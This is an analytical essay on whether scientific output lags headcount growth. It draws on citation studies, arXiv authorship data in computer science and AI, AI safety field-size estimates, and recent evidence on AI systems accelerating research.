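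Chu and Evans studied 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 fields, measuring a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it produced 100,000. The share going to the less cited half of papers fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

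The most cited papers also became harder to displace. The table gives Chu and Evans's estimates for fields of different sizes.

| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Typical time for a successful paper to reach the most cited 0.1% | 9 years | Under 1 year |
| Share of papers with a disruption score above zero | 49% | 13% |

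The second row is the most useful for distinguishing crowding from a delay. In large fields, a smaller proportion of papers ever reach the top, but those that do get there faster. If large fields were slow to recognise new work, successful papers should take longer. Papers in small fields gather citations gradually as readers find them in other papers' references, whereas a paper in a very large field becomes famous almost at once or not at all. So waiting longer would not help most new papers in large fields.

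The other two rows are weaker evidence. Rankings are less stable when citation counts are small. Two papers that usually receive 12 and 10 citations a year will often swap places by chance, but two that receive 1,200 and 1,000 rarely will. Some of the stability in large fields may therefore come from larger citation counts rather than from readers' habits. Critics of the disruption index have also pointed out that its scores are distorted as reference lists grow longer.

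A field's size is also hard to separate from its age. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, consider the possibility that a small new field tries many approaches until it finds a fruitful one, which then attracts more people. In that case, settling on a few central papers would cause the growth rather than result from it. They found that size had an effect beyond that of time, but they say their analysis can't rule out other causes.

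One result suggests that a field's size affects what scholars cite. Even veteran scholars cited the most famous papers more often when their field was publishing a lot, and the field's size when they wrote mattered much more than its size when they entered. So the pattern doesn't come just from newcomers who have been taught to cite the classics.

But a field can make progress while its most cited papers stay the same. The most cited article in molecular biology every year since 1982 has been a 1976 paper describing a method for measuring how much protein is in a sample. Chu and Evans acknowledge that nobody would call molecular biology stagnant. Researchers may also read mostly in specialities much smaller than the 241 subjects, where a new paper could still attract attention.

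### Can growth alone favour old papers?

Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024), in *The Gerontocratization of Science*, found similar patterns in 16 collections of papers from 1980 to 2019, on subjects from cryptography to criminology. For each year they identified an elite, the smallest set of papers that together received 80% of citations. This elite shrank as a proportion of the literature, and the average age of its papers rose by almost five years. "Gerontocratization" refers to the age of papers, not of researchers, so a field's elite papers could grow older even while newcomers did most of its best current work.

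The share of new papers that went uncited for two years after publication fell in every subject, and the average number of citations a paper received in those two years rose. It seems to have become easier for a new paper to get noticed but harder for it to become one of the most cited.

Many other things changed during those 40 years, including how researchers search for papers, so Houssard and colleagues built a simulation in which only the growth rate varied. Each new paper has ten references. Each reference has an 80% chance of going to an already-cited paper, chosen with probability proportional to its citation count. Otherwise it goes to a random uncited paper. Papers that remain uncited for two years drop out permanently. They ran the simulation 100 times at each growth rate.

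When the number of papers grew faster, citations became more concentrated and the top 50 papers changed less from year to year, even when the researchers compared literatures of the same size. They think so many new papers arrive that each gets too few early citations to compete with papers that are already highly cited.

The simulation shows that growth can produce this pattern without any change in how people choose references. Houssard and colleagues say it doesn't show how much of the real pattern came from growth. In their data, authors also became slightly more likely to cite papers that others had already cited, which by itself would favour the elite. The simulation also treats all papers as equally good, so an outstanding new paper has no better chance of being cited than a mediocre one. Real readers presumably make some effort to find outstanding papers, so the simulation may exaggerate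 how much fast growth hurts those papers.

Newer papers in the simulation have less influence than older ones, even though nobody in it needs training. Someone who measured insight by citations could mistake this difference for a training delay.

### Citations before and after a field's peak

If output lags headcount, output per researcher should rise after a field stops growing, though less sharply in the two-group model. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2021) found something closer to the opposite in 72 fields on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal publication. Each field's share of all arXiv papers rose and then fell more slowly. Papers received the most citations on average before the field peaked, during what the study calls the adoption phase.

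Crowding is one possible reason. The first people to enter a promising field may take the best problems and leave smaller ones for those who follow. But causation could also run the other way. Singh and colleagues suggest that the most cited papers may be the foundational work that attracted researchers to their fields.

Timing gives early papers a further advantage. A paper that appears just before a boom can be cited by everyone who publishes during it, while an equally good paper from the end of the boom appears when the number of researchers who might cite it is falling. Counting only the citations from a paper's first five years, as Singh and colleagues also did, doesn't remove this advantage, because those years may include the boom. Later papers could therefore receive fewer citations even if they contained more insight, so the result is not good evidence against a lag.

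Singh and colleagues also found that a field's earliest papers came from small teams of people early in their careers. On average, authors were 8% of the way through their own arXiv papers in the field's first phase and 60% in its last. Because arXiv opened only in 1991, a professor with thirty years of publications who first posted there in 1992 would count as being at the very start of a career. The finding is therefore weaker support than it appears for Kuhn's claim that new paradigms come from the young. The study also covered only authors who had given arXiv a unique identifier, a group that Singh and colleagues describe as small and possibly biased.

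The evidence is stronger that early authors had wider interests. They posted papers in an average of 17 fields over their careers, compared with 8 for authors in the final phase, and the fields they combined were further apart. This fits the evidence that people with experience in other subjects are a good source of new ideas.

A field's share can also fall without the field losing people. The number of papers on arXiv grew by about 12% a year, doubling every six years, so a field whose share fell by 5% a year would still have published about 7% more papers each year.

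### Steady growth in category theory

Category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures shared by different mathematical subjects, has grown without a sudden surge. *Mapping Category Theory* (Llanos, Angarita and colleagues, 2026) counted a few dozen active authors a year before 1960 and more than 1,500 today. Annual publications reached about 500 in the 1970s and have stayed above 800 for the past decade, so they grew by an average of only a little over 1% a year between those periods. About half of the 13,392 authors have published one paper on the subject, and around 8% have published ten or more.

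In category theory, the proportion of active authors who are new has been roughly stable since the 1980s, even though the number of new authors has risen. This shows that a field can grow for decades without newcomers swamping its core. McAleese's calculation assumes a stable proportion like this. The models of steady growth predict one however long newcomers take to contribute, so category theory can't show how long that is.

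The number of topics in the field has also grown, from a handful to more than 3,000. The ten most common appeared in about 45% of its publications in the 1950s but only 15–20% in recent decades. Changes in the classification system account for some of this. Still, new topics give recruits more areas to work in, which may be why crowding is less of a problem at this pace. In computer science, by contrast, where the number of authors grew exponentially, Wu and colleagues found that papers per active author fell from 1.1 to 0.7. Neither figure measures insight, and larger teams alone could explain the fall.

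### Lag or crowding?

The table compares the cases. None of them clearly shows output falling behind headcount and then catching up as recruits mature.

| Case | Size of the change | Comparison | Outcome | When it appeared | Lag or crowding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet mathematicians | 336 trained researchers, who wrote about 4% of the American papers counted | Americans with more or less similar work | Those with similar work published less | Within a few years, and lasted to 2008 | Crowding |
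| NIH budget | Doubled in five years | Before and after | Low success rates and fewer laboratories led by young scientists | Within ten years of the doubling | Can't tell |
| Large fields | 1,000 to 100,000 papers a year | Smaller fields and earlier years | Fewer new papers became central | No single date | Crowding of attention, with an unknown effect on insight |
| Sixteen collections of papers | Rapid growth from 1980 to 2019 | Earlier years, and a simulation | Elite papers became almost five years older | Over four decades | Probably crowding of attention |
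| Fields on arXiv | Rise and fall of 72 fields | Phases of each field | Citations per paper were highest before the peak | Before the peak | Can't tell |
| Category theory | A few dozen to over 1,500 active authors | Earlier decades | Stable share of new authors | Since the 1980s | Can't tell |

The Soviet case is the clearest because the recruits didn't need training, and Borjas and Doran could compare people in the same country who faced different amounts of competition. In the lag equation, the lag *c* was close to zero, but the yield per researcher *k* fell for the Americans most affected. A forecast that assumed a constant *k* would have overestimated their output, however long a delay it allowed for.

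In the NIH and arXiv cases, several things changed at once. The health research boom brought in money and students, and the money stopped growing before most of the students were old enough to lead laboratories. On arXiv, a field's popularity attracted new authors, as well as new readers who cited existing authors. A funder could learn much more from a surge if it created lasting posts for untrained recruits, kept funding per researcher constant, and tracked the quality of the recruits' work for at least a decade.

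## What AI research shows about newcomers and established authors

AI-related subjects accounted for about 70% of the growth in computer science papers on arXiv between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the growth in computer science came from new authors and how much from established ones. Paper counts don't measure insight, but these records show more clearly than most what happens when many newcomers enter a field.

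### More authors, not more papers each

Li and colleagues divide the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so everyone on a four-person paper gets a quarter of a paper. The credit for each paper then adds up to one, which makes this equation exact:

papers = authors × average papers per author

The number of papers equals the number of authors times the average output per author, so on a logarithmic scale, growth in papers is the sum of growth in authors and the change in output per author. Over the same period, the yearly number of computer science papers on arXiv rose about 12-fold. The number of authors rose about 14-fold, and average output fell from 0.58 papers a year to 0.50. On the logarithmic scale, the rise in authors therefore accounts for 106% of the growth in papers, and the fall in output per author for −6%. At ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, submissions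 rose 23.9-fold between 2017 and 2025, while the number of authors rose 25-fold.

Publication lists give a different impression because they count a coauthored paper in full for every author. The average author's name appeared on 2.36 papers a year at the end of the period, up from 1.54. But the average paper had 4.75 authors, up from 2.64, so each author did, on average, a smaller share of the work.

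The growth of arXiv also overstates how fast the field has grown. Between 2010 and 2023, formal computer science publications only doubled, while arXiv papers rose 12-fold. Part of the difference comes from researchers who already published in journals and at conferences and then started posting preprints.

Output roughly kept pace with the number of authors, as the headcount view predicts. But the number of authors grew fairly steadily, averaging about 23% a year over the whole period and 19% a year from 2021 to 2025, so a lag would have produced nearly the same result. To learn more, we have to look at individual authors.

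### Who wrote the extra papers

Li and colleagues sorted authors by whether they had posted a computer science paper in 2021, in 2025, or in both years. The last column of this table is the number of authors multiplied by their average output.

| Authors | Number | Papers each, 2021 | Papers each, 2025 | Change in papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New since 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.328 | +66,900 |
| Returning after an absence | 36,574 | – | 0.493 | +18,000 |
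| Active in both years | 68,081 | 0.699 | 0.988 | +19,700 |
| Active in 2021 only | 87,539 | 0.342 | – | −29,900 |

New and returning authors supplied 113.8% of the net gain of about 75,000 papers. The figure is above 100% because some of their papers replaced those of authors who had stopped publishing.

By 2025, people who had joined since 2021 made up two-thirds of the authors and wrote 44% of the papers. The lag equation with *c* = 5 implies that they wrote none, so a strict five-year lag is wrong for papers if the lag is counted from someone's first appearance on arXiv.

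The most prolific authors were mostly established researchers. In 2025, about 2,500 people earned credit for more than four papers each. They were 0.8% of all authors and wrote 11% of the papers. About nine in ten of them had already been active in 2021, compared with 22% of all 2025 authors. This fits the experience view, but only 558 of them had been that prolific in 2021, so most had risen into the group within four years. Because coauthors share credit, someone whose papers all have five authors needs more than 20 papers a year to qualify. Most of the group presumably run large laboratories or join many collaborations, so their output probably reflects their position more than how many ideas they have.

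In 2025, new authors wrote a third as much as authors who had also been active in 2021. Some of this gap comes from who stays rather than from inexperience, because many new authors will soon leave. Authors who were active in 2021 but not in 2025 averaged 0.342 papers in 2021, almost exactly what new authors averaged in 2025. Those who were still active in 2025 had written twice as much as the leavers in 2021, before gaining four more years of experience.

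The authors who stayed raised their output by 41%, which could be an effect of experience. But when Li and colleagues grouped authors by how much they had published in 2018–2020, average first-author output rose in every group, and most among the top 1%, who presumably had the least left to learn. For the same people in the top 5%, the average rose by about a third while the median stayed at two first-author papers a year, so a minority produced most of the increase.

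A change in a field's methods can also make established authors more productive. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) counted 157,856 authors of AI preprints on arXiv from 1993 to 2019, only 1,498 of whom had posted one before 2000. This group's productivity peaked in 2013, perhaps because of the rise of deep learning.

### New to arXiv, but not to research

About three-quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had published somewhere before. The largest group had published in computer science. Most of those who had published only in other subjects came from engineering, the life sciences or medicine.

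A cardiologist with twenty years of publications counts as a new author here when she posts her first paper on reading heart scans with a neural network, and so does a student publishing for the first time. We therefore can't learn much about how quickly beginners become productive from the large share of papers by new authors. That share is better evidence that a field can grow quickly by attracting experienced researchers.

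A growing share of new arXiv authors have no record of publishing in computer science. Between 2010 and 2024, the yearly number of new authors who had already published in the field rose about 7-fold, while the number with no earlier publications on record rose 21-fold and the number who had published only in other subjects rose 20-fold. If the subject itself takes years to learn, today's new authors have more left to learn on average than those of 2010 did.

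### Who stays

Li and colleagues also followed people whose first computer science paper, in any venue, appeared between 2010 and 2022. The date of that paper is closer to when a person entered the field than the date of their first arXiv paper.

| First paper | People | Published again within three years | Published in the third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an established computer science coauthor | 158,870 | 70.7% | 41.4% |
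| With newcomers only | 15,331 | 51.5% | 27.7% |

An established coauthor may teach a newcomer how to choose problems, or simply include them in the next paper. But the two groups probably also differed from the start. A newcomer with an established coauthor is more likely to be a doctoral student with several years of funding left, while a team of only newcomers might be engineers writing up one project. The 19-percentage-point gap is therefore best treated as an upper limit on what the coauthor contributes.

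If even part of the gap is a real effect, a field that grows faster than its supply of supervisors will lose more of its recruits. About 91% of the newcomers had an established coauthor, so computer science does not seem to have outgrown its supply of supervisors by 2022.

People who stop publishing may still be doing research. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to official employment records. Between 2001 and 2019, the share working in industry rose from 48% to 68%, but industry's share of AI papers rose only from about 27% to 32%. Three years after leaving a university for industry, researchers published about 65% fewer papers a year, relative to similar people who had moved between universities, and their patents had risen about sixfold.

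Studies that count papers will therefore record many productive people as having left. This error matters most for newcomers, because young researchers are the most likely to move to industry. The share of academic AI researchers under 40 who did so each year rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021.

### Do the arXiv figures imply a lag?

We can use the figures for 2021 and 2025 to estimate a lag for papers. In 2025, the average author wrote 0.493 papers and the average continuing author wrote 0.988. If the other authors would eventually write as much as continuing authors, the field was producing half of what the same people eventually could, so its effective headcount was 50% of its actual headcount. With the number of authors growing 19% a year, that corresponds to a lag of about four years.

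But many of the new authors will never write that much. The 2021 authors, including those who later stopped, averaged 0.498 papers. If the new authors eventually average 0.498 instead of 0.988, effective headcount was 81% of actual headcount and the lag was only about 1.2 years.

The same records are consistent with a lag of either one year or four years, depending on what happens to people who haven't yet had time to leave. Most of these people had published before they joined arXiv, so both estimates leave out much of their training. The records therefore don't support any particular value of *c*, even for papers.

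### Career age and influential papers

AI researchers seem to produce influential work at very different stages of their careers, if we judge influence by citations and widely used methods instead of paper counts.

Many published researchers are beginners. According to *The State of NLP Literature* (2019), the median person who published in the main archive of language-processing research in 2018 was in their second year of publishing there, and 44.9% were publishing there for the first time. The average was 5.4 years, because a few people had been publishing there for decades. These figures cover everyone who published, so they don't show who wrote the important papers.

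In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether experience predicts citations to AI conference papers. The average number of years since the authors' first papers made no difference once the model accounted for their average h-index, team size, subfield, year and whether they worked in universities or companies. Teams with a higher average h-index did receive more citations.

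This does not show that experience is useless, because the model adjusts for the h-index. Suppose two teams both have an average h-index of 20, but one took eight years to reach it and the other took 25. The model treats them as equals apart from their age, although the first has been much more successful per year. If experience helps people write better papers, it also raises their h-index, so the adjustment hides that benefit. It is safer to conclude that past success predicts citations better than years of experience do.

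Companies' research teams were more likely than university teams to write highly cited papers. Their junior members were also more experienced, with about 5.4 years since their first paper, compared with 3.4 for junior members of university teams. But computing power probably matters much more than those two extra years of experience. In a list of notable language and vision models, industry teams accounted for 25 of the state-of-the-art models proposed in 2022 and university teams for two.

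More recent data also show that a good record helps. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) tested whether authors' earlier citations could identify which new AI papers would soon become highly cited, or "hits". In several checks, papers with an author in the system's catalogue had 1.7 to 2 times the hit rate of comparable papers without one. Yet 91.4% of the hits had no author the system could match to its catalogue. Some of those authors may have been established researchers missing from the catalogue, so they can't all be counted as newcomers. Catalogued authors must also have been rare, since their papers made up only 8.6% of the hits despite their higher hit rate.

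*KnowMe Paper Radar* found that papers posted in a burst by the same first author reached the top tenth for citations only about half as often as other papers from the same month. A high paper count is therefore a poor sign of influence, at least when the papers come all at once. Early citations may partly reflect the author's fame, however, as the paper acknowledges.

The evidence on the most important methods comes mostly from individual careers. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever were graduate students when they and their professor, Geoffrey Hinton, developed AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep-learning boom. *Turing Award elites revisited* (2021) examined the careers of eight winners of computing's most prestigious prize. Their papers with more than 1,000 citations mostly appeared in years when they published a lot, but those years could come early, late or at scattered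 points in a career. This resembles the random-impact rule found among physicists. Eight prizewinners are too few to estimate a typical delay, and the sample excludes people who trained for just as long without success.

Newer AI researchers have also gained recognition faster. *Voices of Her* (2023) found that those who first published after 2012 took fewer years to reach 100 citations than those who started earlier. But there are now many more people to cite them. A comparison like this can also mislead if it includes only people who have already reached 100 citations. Someone who started in 2015 and needed ten years to get there would not have been counted by 2023, so the comparison would leave out the slowest newer researchers while including the slowest older ones.

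Established researchers' expertise also took several years to lose its value during the deep-learning boom, even though the field was changing quickly. In the October 2026 revision of *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li found that researchers who kept to their old topics faced almost no penalty in citation rank from 2013 to 2015. The penalty then grew until 2022.

The revision also found no ideal amount of change. The most common overlap with a researcher's earlier work was 25–50%, which appeared in about 60% of the yearly records after 2012. But citation rank kept rising as overlap fell, while the number of papers declined. A newcomer with no old topics to give up would avoid this trade-off, though the study covered only people who had published before the boom.

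### Larger teams and longer reference lists

In 2024, Charlie Harrison looked for signs that the burden of knowledge was growing in AI, using 5,186 papers from twelve long-running AI journals and conferences and 1,422 prominent arXiv papers. The numbers of authors and references per paper had both risen, and faster on arXiv.

A commenter objected that publishing habits could explain both trends. Graduate students now face pressure to write more papers, and they can do so by collaborating on one another's. The arXiv figures fit this objection well, since authors now put their names on 53% more papers than in 2010–2012 while earning less credit in total. Harrison agreed that the original conclusion was too strong and described the result as a small addition to other evidence for the burden of knowledge, such as the rising age of inventors.

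On arXiv, the number of authors grew slightly faster than the number of papers. The commenter also expected papers to have grown faster, which would make ideas look easier to find. But the comparison doesn't show how much research time each idea took, because an arXiv author may have helped with just one experiment on a ten-person paper.

Harrison did not separate first-time authors from experienced ones, so even if the burden is growing, these data can't show whether newcomers are training for longer or just joining bigger teams.

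### Hiring the students of leading scientists

Companies seem to value a few AI researchers far more than the rest. According to Akcigit and colleagues, the top 1% of AI researchers in American industry earned about $1.9 million in 2021, after adjusting for inflation, up from $595,000 in 2001. Companies don't seem to be paying for long experience, since the best-paid researchers were not much older than their colleagues. The median age of the top tenth of earners in industry was 41, down from 44 and only four years above the median for all AI researchers in industry. Pay also depends on what a company can sell, so this is weak evidence about insight.

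Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, tried to measure how much people trained by leading AI scientists add to a company's output. They identified about 2,000 of the most cited AI scientists and traced some 22,000 of their students and postdoctoral researchers who took jobs in the United States. They then compared publicly traded companies' output with the number of these former trainees each employed, adjusting for capital, staff and research spending.

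The estimates imply that doubling the number of these graduates goes with about 4–9% more output. Baviskar and colleagues give 6–13%, but they read their coefficients as the effect of doubling, which slightly overstates the increase. The study doesn't compare these graduates with people trained by less eminent scientists, so it can't show what the graduates learned from their advisers. Companies that expect to do well may also hire more of them.

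The study's results can't show how long the graduates took to contribute after they were hired, because it counts everyone hired so far. A company with 50 of these graduates this year might have had 47 last year, and the two counts will predict its output almost equally well. The abstract describes effects that strengthen over time, which sounds like a delay before recruits become fully productive, but the estimates are slightly smaller for the previous year's number of graduates than for the current year's. The graduates had also finished their doctorates or postdoctoral training before they were hired, so they had already done most of their learning.

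### How fast AI safety has grown

AI safety prompted the original claim about a lag. In 2022, McAleese estimated that the field had about 300 technical researchers and 100 others, with the technical group growing by 28% a year. In later comments on the forum post *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*, McAleese put the 2025 figures at about 600 technical researchers and 500 others.

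A rise from 300 to 600 in three years is 26% a year, but the curve McAleese fitted to the 2025 data gives 21%. The main reason is probably that the newer calculation assumes each organisation has always had its present number of staff, which makes the field look too large in its early years. McAleese agreed with a reader who thought the resulting figure of about 50 researchers for 2015 was too high. The reader guessed at most 30. Growth from 50 to 600 over ten years averages 28% a year, while growth from 30 averages 35%.

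If output lags headcount by five years, 600 researchers would produce as much as about 230 fully productive ones if the field had been growing at 21% a year, 175 at 28% and 135 at 35%. So someone who knew the lag exactly but not the growth rate could still be wrong about current output by a factor of almost two. The total of 600 may also be too low, since McAleese suspects that safety research in universities has grown faster than the organisations in these counts.

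The number of newcomers also depends heavily on whom we count. By one estimate, AI safety research fellowships will have 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, several times the number of technical researchers in 2025. If one in ten graduates took a full-time technical job, they would add more than a third to the 2025 headcount in a single year. Many fellowships accept under 3% of applicants, yet many also leave places unfilled. A lack of places therefore can't be the only limit on growth, though a lack of suitable supervisors might be.

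Graduation figures don't show when fellows start to contribute insight. A fellow might publish within months, as porby thought talented newcomers to machine learning could, by carrying out a project that a mentor designed. The same person might need years to come up with a comparable project alone. To measure the delay, training programmes such as MATS would need to follow all their participants, including those who leave the field, for several years and ask independent researchers which of the participants' later results changed anyone else's work. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help to show how much the programme shortened the delay.

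### Do alignment researchers build on one another's work?

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that adding researchers may do little to speed up alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Soares thinks researchers mostly don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. The reason Soares gives is that each person with a promising vision of the problem starts in a new direction, so John Wentworth's work doesn't much speed up Eliezer Yudkowsky's or Paul Christiano's. Assistants and the occasional like-minded colleague might make one of these people twice as fast, but Soares had tried to get several research leaders to work in the same direction and failed.

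Soares illustrates the worry with a deliberately crude example in which every visionary succeeds, but only after 30 years on their own path. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first visionary starts, however many others join.

Soares thinks that new leaders in alignment add little speed because they are too different to combine their efforts. Benson-Tilsen argues almost the opposite, that new AI researchers add little because they follow the same ideas as one another. Both could be right about different people, but the remedies conflict. Encouraging newcomers to spread out would reduce crowding but leave them with even less in common to build on.

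The example depends on every path taking the same time, and Soares acknowledges that real paths differ. Suppose instead that each path takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely. One researcher needs 30 years on average. If four researchers start together on separate paths, the first to succeed needs 24 years on average, and with nineteen researchers the average falls to 21. Extra people help, but with rapidly diminishing returns. They help even less if they start late, because someone who joins in year 10 can't finish before year 30.

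Extra researchers are much more valuable if most research paths fail. If each researcher takes a different path, and each path independently has a one-in-ten chance of ever working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% with five researchers and 88% with twenty. Adding researchers can therefore make success far more likely even if they never speed one another up. For someone who doubts that any current approach will work, this is a stronger reason to recruit than speed.

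Replies to Soares were mostly sympathetic. One commenter thought that new fields usually need 30 to 40 years to mature, because the first young researchers follow the founders and proper criticism takes another generation. The commenter knew of no case where anyone had shortened this period. Another asked whether anybody had estimated what fraction of the work has to happen in sequence, which is the most important number for the argument.

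The argument is also strongest for people who set out whole research agendas. McAleese's largest categories of technical staff in 2025 included language model safety and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers in these areas can share models, data and experimental methods, and one group can test another's result soon after it appears. Few recruits to these areas need a vision of the entire problem.

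The lag depends on when a researcher first contributes, which can be long before the problem is solved. In Soares's example, solving alignment takes 30 years from the start, but a researcher on that path could publish useful partial results in the second year. The 30 years are also an assumption chosen to make the reasoning clear, so they are not an estimate of *c*, and neither are the five years used in the examples above.

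## Whether the delay holds when AI systems do research

All of the delays measured so far are for people, who had to learn a subject before they could add to it. AI tools might help newcomers contribute sooner. AI systems might also do the research themselves, which would change forecasts much more, because a company can train a model once and then run thousands of copies of it.

### Scientists who use AI

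*AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers 67.9 million papers from 1980 to 2024 in six natural sciences, about 1.6% of which used AI. It counts scientists as junior until they first lead a research team. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 6.8 years to become leaders, compared with 10.9 years for those who didn't use it, and were 32% more likely to become leaders at all.

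A four-year reduction would remove most of a five-year lag. But leading a team is a position, like holding a major grant, and AI users may become team leaders sooner without learning any faster. They may have been more ambitious to begin with, or worked in better-funded laboratories. AI use is also concentrated in recent years, so the average for AI users probably leaves out many slower ones, who were still junior when the data ended.

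Team size could also explain some of the difference. The average AI team had about five members, and the average non-AI team had between six and seven. If every team has one leader, the smaller teams have about 30% more leadership roles per member.

The study didn't compare how much junior and established scientists gained from AI, but it found that teams using AI had 36% fewer junior members and 16% fewer established ones. AI may therefore speed up the careers of juniors who find positions while reducing the number of positions. If software takes over the routine work that used to justify hiring students, a field could lose part of its future core, and its output of insight might not fall until years later.

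Hao and colleagues found that researchers who used AI published 67% more papers a year and received about three times as many citations. In equal-sized samples, however, AI papers covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than other papers did. Papers that built on the same AI paper were also 24% less likely to cite one another, and some researchers did overlapping work, apparently without knowing it. This looks like crowding, so the gain in each person's output may overstate the gain to the field. But the study mostly covers older kinds of machine learning, so it can't show what happens when an assistant can write a whole proof.

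### Papers without understanding

Theoretical computer scientists already have such assistants. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) gives the reasons for experimental rules at STOC, one of the field's leading conferences. The programme committee thinks AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but they can submit at most five papers, the submissions are public and carry their names, and each one needs a video in which an author explains the work.

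The video is meant to test whether an author understands the subject. Until recently, conferences could treat the proof of an important theorem as good evidence of this, because hardly anyone could produce one without years of study. If a newcomer can now get a proof from a model, they could make a first substantial contribution within months and still be years away from knowing which problem to attempt next.

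AI may leave a paper's authors little of the thinking, as a paper from November 2026 shows. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Khanna, Putterman and Song, solved a decades-old problem about how quickly a computer can find the set of links that connects a network with the smallest total weight. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost*, from the same month, already cites the result.

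Verifying and simplifying a proof like this normally takes expertise, so the case doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same. But computers can increasingly do the checking. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* comes with files in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify a proof. Choosing the problem also took little judgement, because everybody in the field already knew it was worth solving. In a younger field, where people disagree about which questions are important, a newcomer with the same tools would have fewer agreed problems to work on.

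AI might also ease the burden of knowledge. In Benjamin Jones's model, someone who knows only 40% of a subject needs colleagues who know the rest. An AI system trained on the whole literature could replace some of those colleagues, so newcomers could start work after learning less. But they might never learn the rest. If people acquire judgement by working through failed proofs, newcomers who skip that stage will publish early but join the core later or never. Studies that measure the delay by when newcomers publish would show it shrinking whether or not this happens.

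### Adding AI labour to the lag equation

A human recruit needs years of training, and so does the next one. A developer trains an AI model once and can then copy it, so the thousandth copy can start work on the same day as the first. We can add this to the lag equation by counting AI labour in core researchers:

*I*(*t*) = *k* × [*N*(*t* − *c*) + *M*(*t* − *d*)]

Here *N* is human headcount and *c* the human lag, as before. *M* is the amount of AI labour developers set out to create in a year, and *d* is the time before it starts work. If they only want more copies of an existing model and have spare computers, *d* is close to zero. If they need a better model, *d* is the time it takes to train and deploy one. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a page of short posts on LessWrong, gives outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs and an inferred gap of five to six months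 between two recent generations of OpenAI's models. If developers have to build a data centre first, *d* could be years.

The assumed lag in the table is five years for humans and half a year for AI. The average lag is weighted by each group's share of effective labour.

| AI's share of effective labour | Average lag | Gain from doubling the number of people, after five years | Gain from doubling AI labour, after half a year |
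|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 100% | None |
| Half | 2.8 years | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 1 year | 10% | 90% |

In this model, people still take as long to train as before. The lag in total output falls because people do less of the work, which also means a funder gains less by recruiting them.

The equation assumes that AI labour can replace a core researcher completely, and that a thousand copies are worth a thousand times as much as one. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Copies of one model have the same training, so they will tend to try the same things, a complaint Benson-Tilsen made about human recruits. Developers can give copies different instructions or different papers to read, but extra copies probably still add less variety than extra people. Each copy also uses computing power that could otherwise run experiments.

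### Labour and computing power

Recent models of automated AI research estimate how much extra labour AI systems already supply. Much of the discussion concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports METR's finding that the capabilities of Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR thought that automation by AI was probably the large majority of the reason the faster pace was continuing.

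Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to produce this result. In the model, progress comes from better methods and larger training runs. If each accounted for half of past progress, and progress doubles while growth in computing power stays the same, better methods have to contribute three times as much as before. If better methods accounted for two-thirds, they would have to contribute 2.5 times as much. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's part in the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

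Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

rate of finding better methods = constant × √labour × √computing power

With computing power unchanged, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough guess for the current figure is ten times, and Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

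The answer depends heavily on the square roots. If labour mattered half as much as computing power, tripling the rate would take 27 times the labour. If labour mattered twice as much, it would take about five times. Direct evidence is much less precise. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, a collection of unpolished research updates, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies each researcher has sped up more than twofold.

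If labour has really grown tenfold, we might expect Anthropic to be in the last row of the table, with human recruits adding very little. But Cotra compares the speed-up to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside, not to a company with ten times the staff. Every researcher then becomes more productive, and the equation changes to

*I*(*t*) = *k* × *u*(*t* − *d*) × *N*(*t* − *c*)

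where *u* is the speed-up. Doubling the number of people now doubles output after five years, however large *u* is. The human lag applies in full to growth that comes from hiring, and only growth that comes from better AI escapes it. Whether human training still matters for forecasts therefore depends on whether AI systems replace core researchers or assist them. If newcomers also learned ten times as fast, their five years of training would take six months, but a company's overall progress can't show how quickly its recruits learn.

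Cotra assumes that human labour grows at a steady rate through hiring and includes no training delay. Leaving out the delay probably makes little difference, since a constant delay would not change a steady growth rate.

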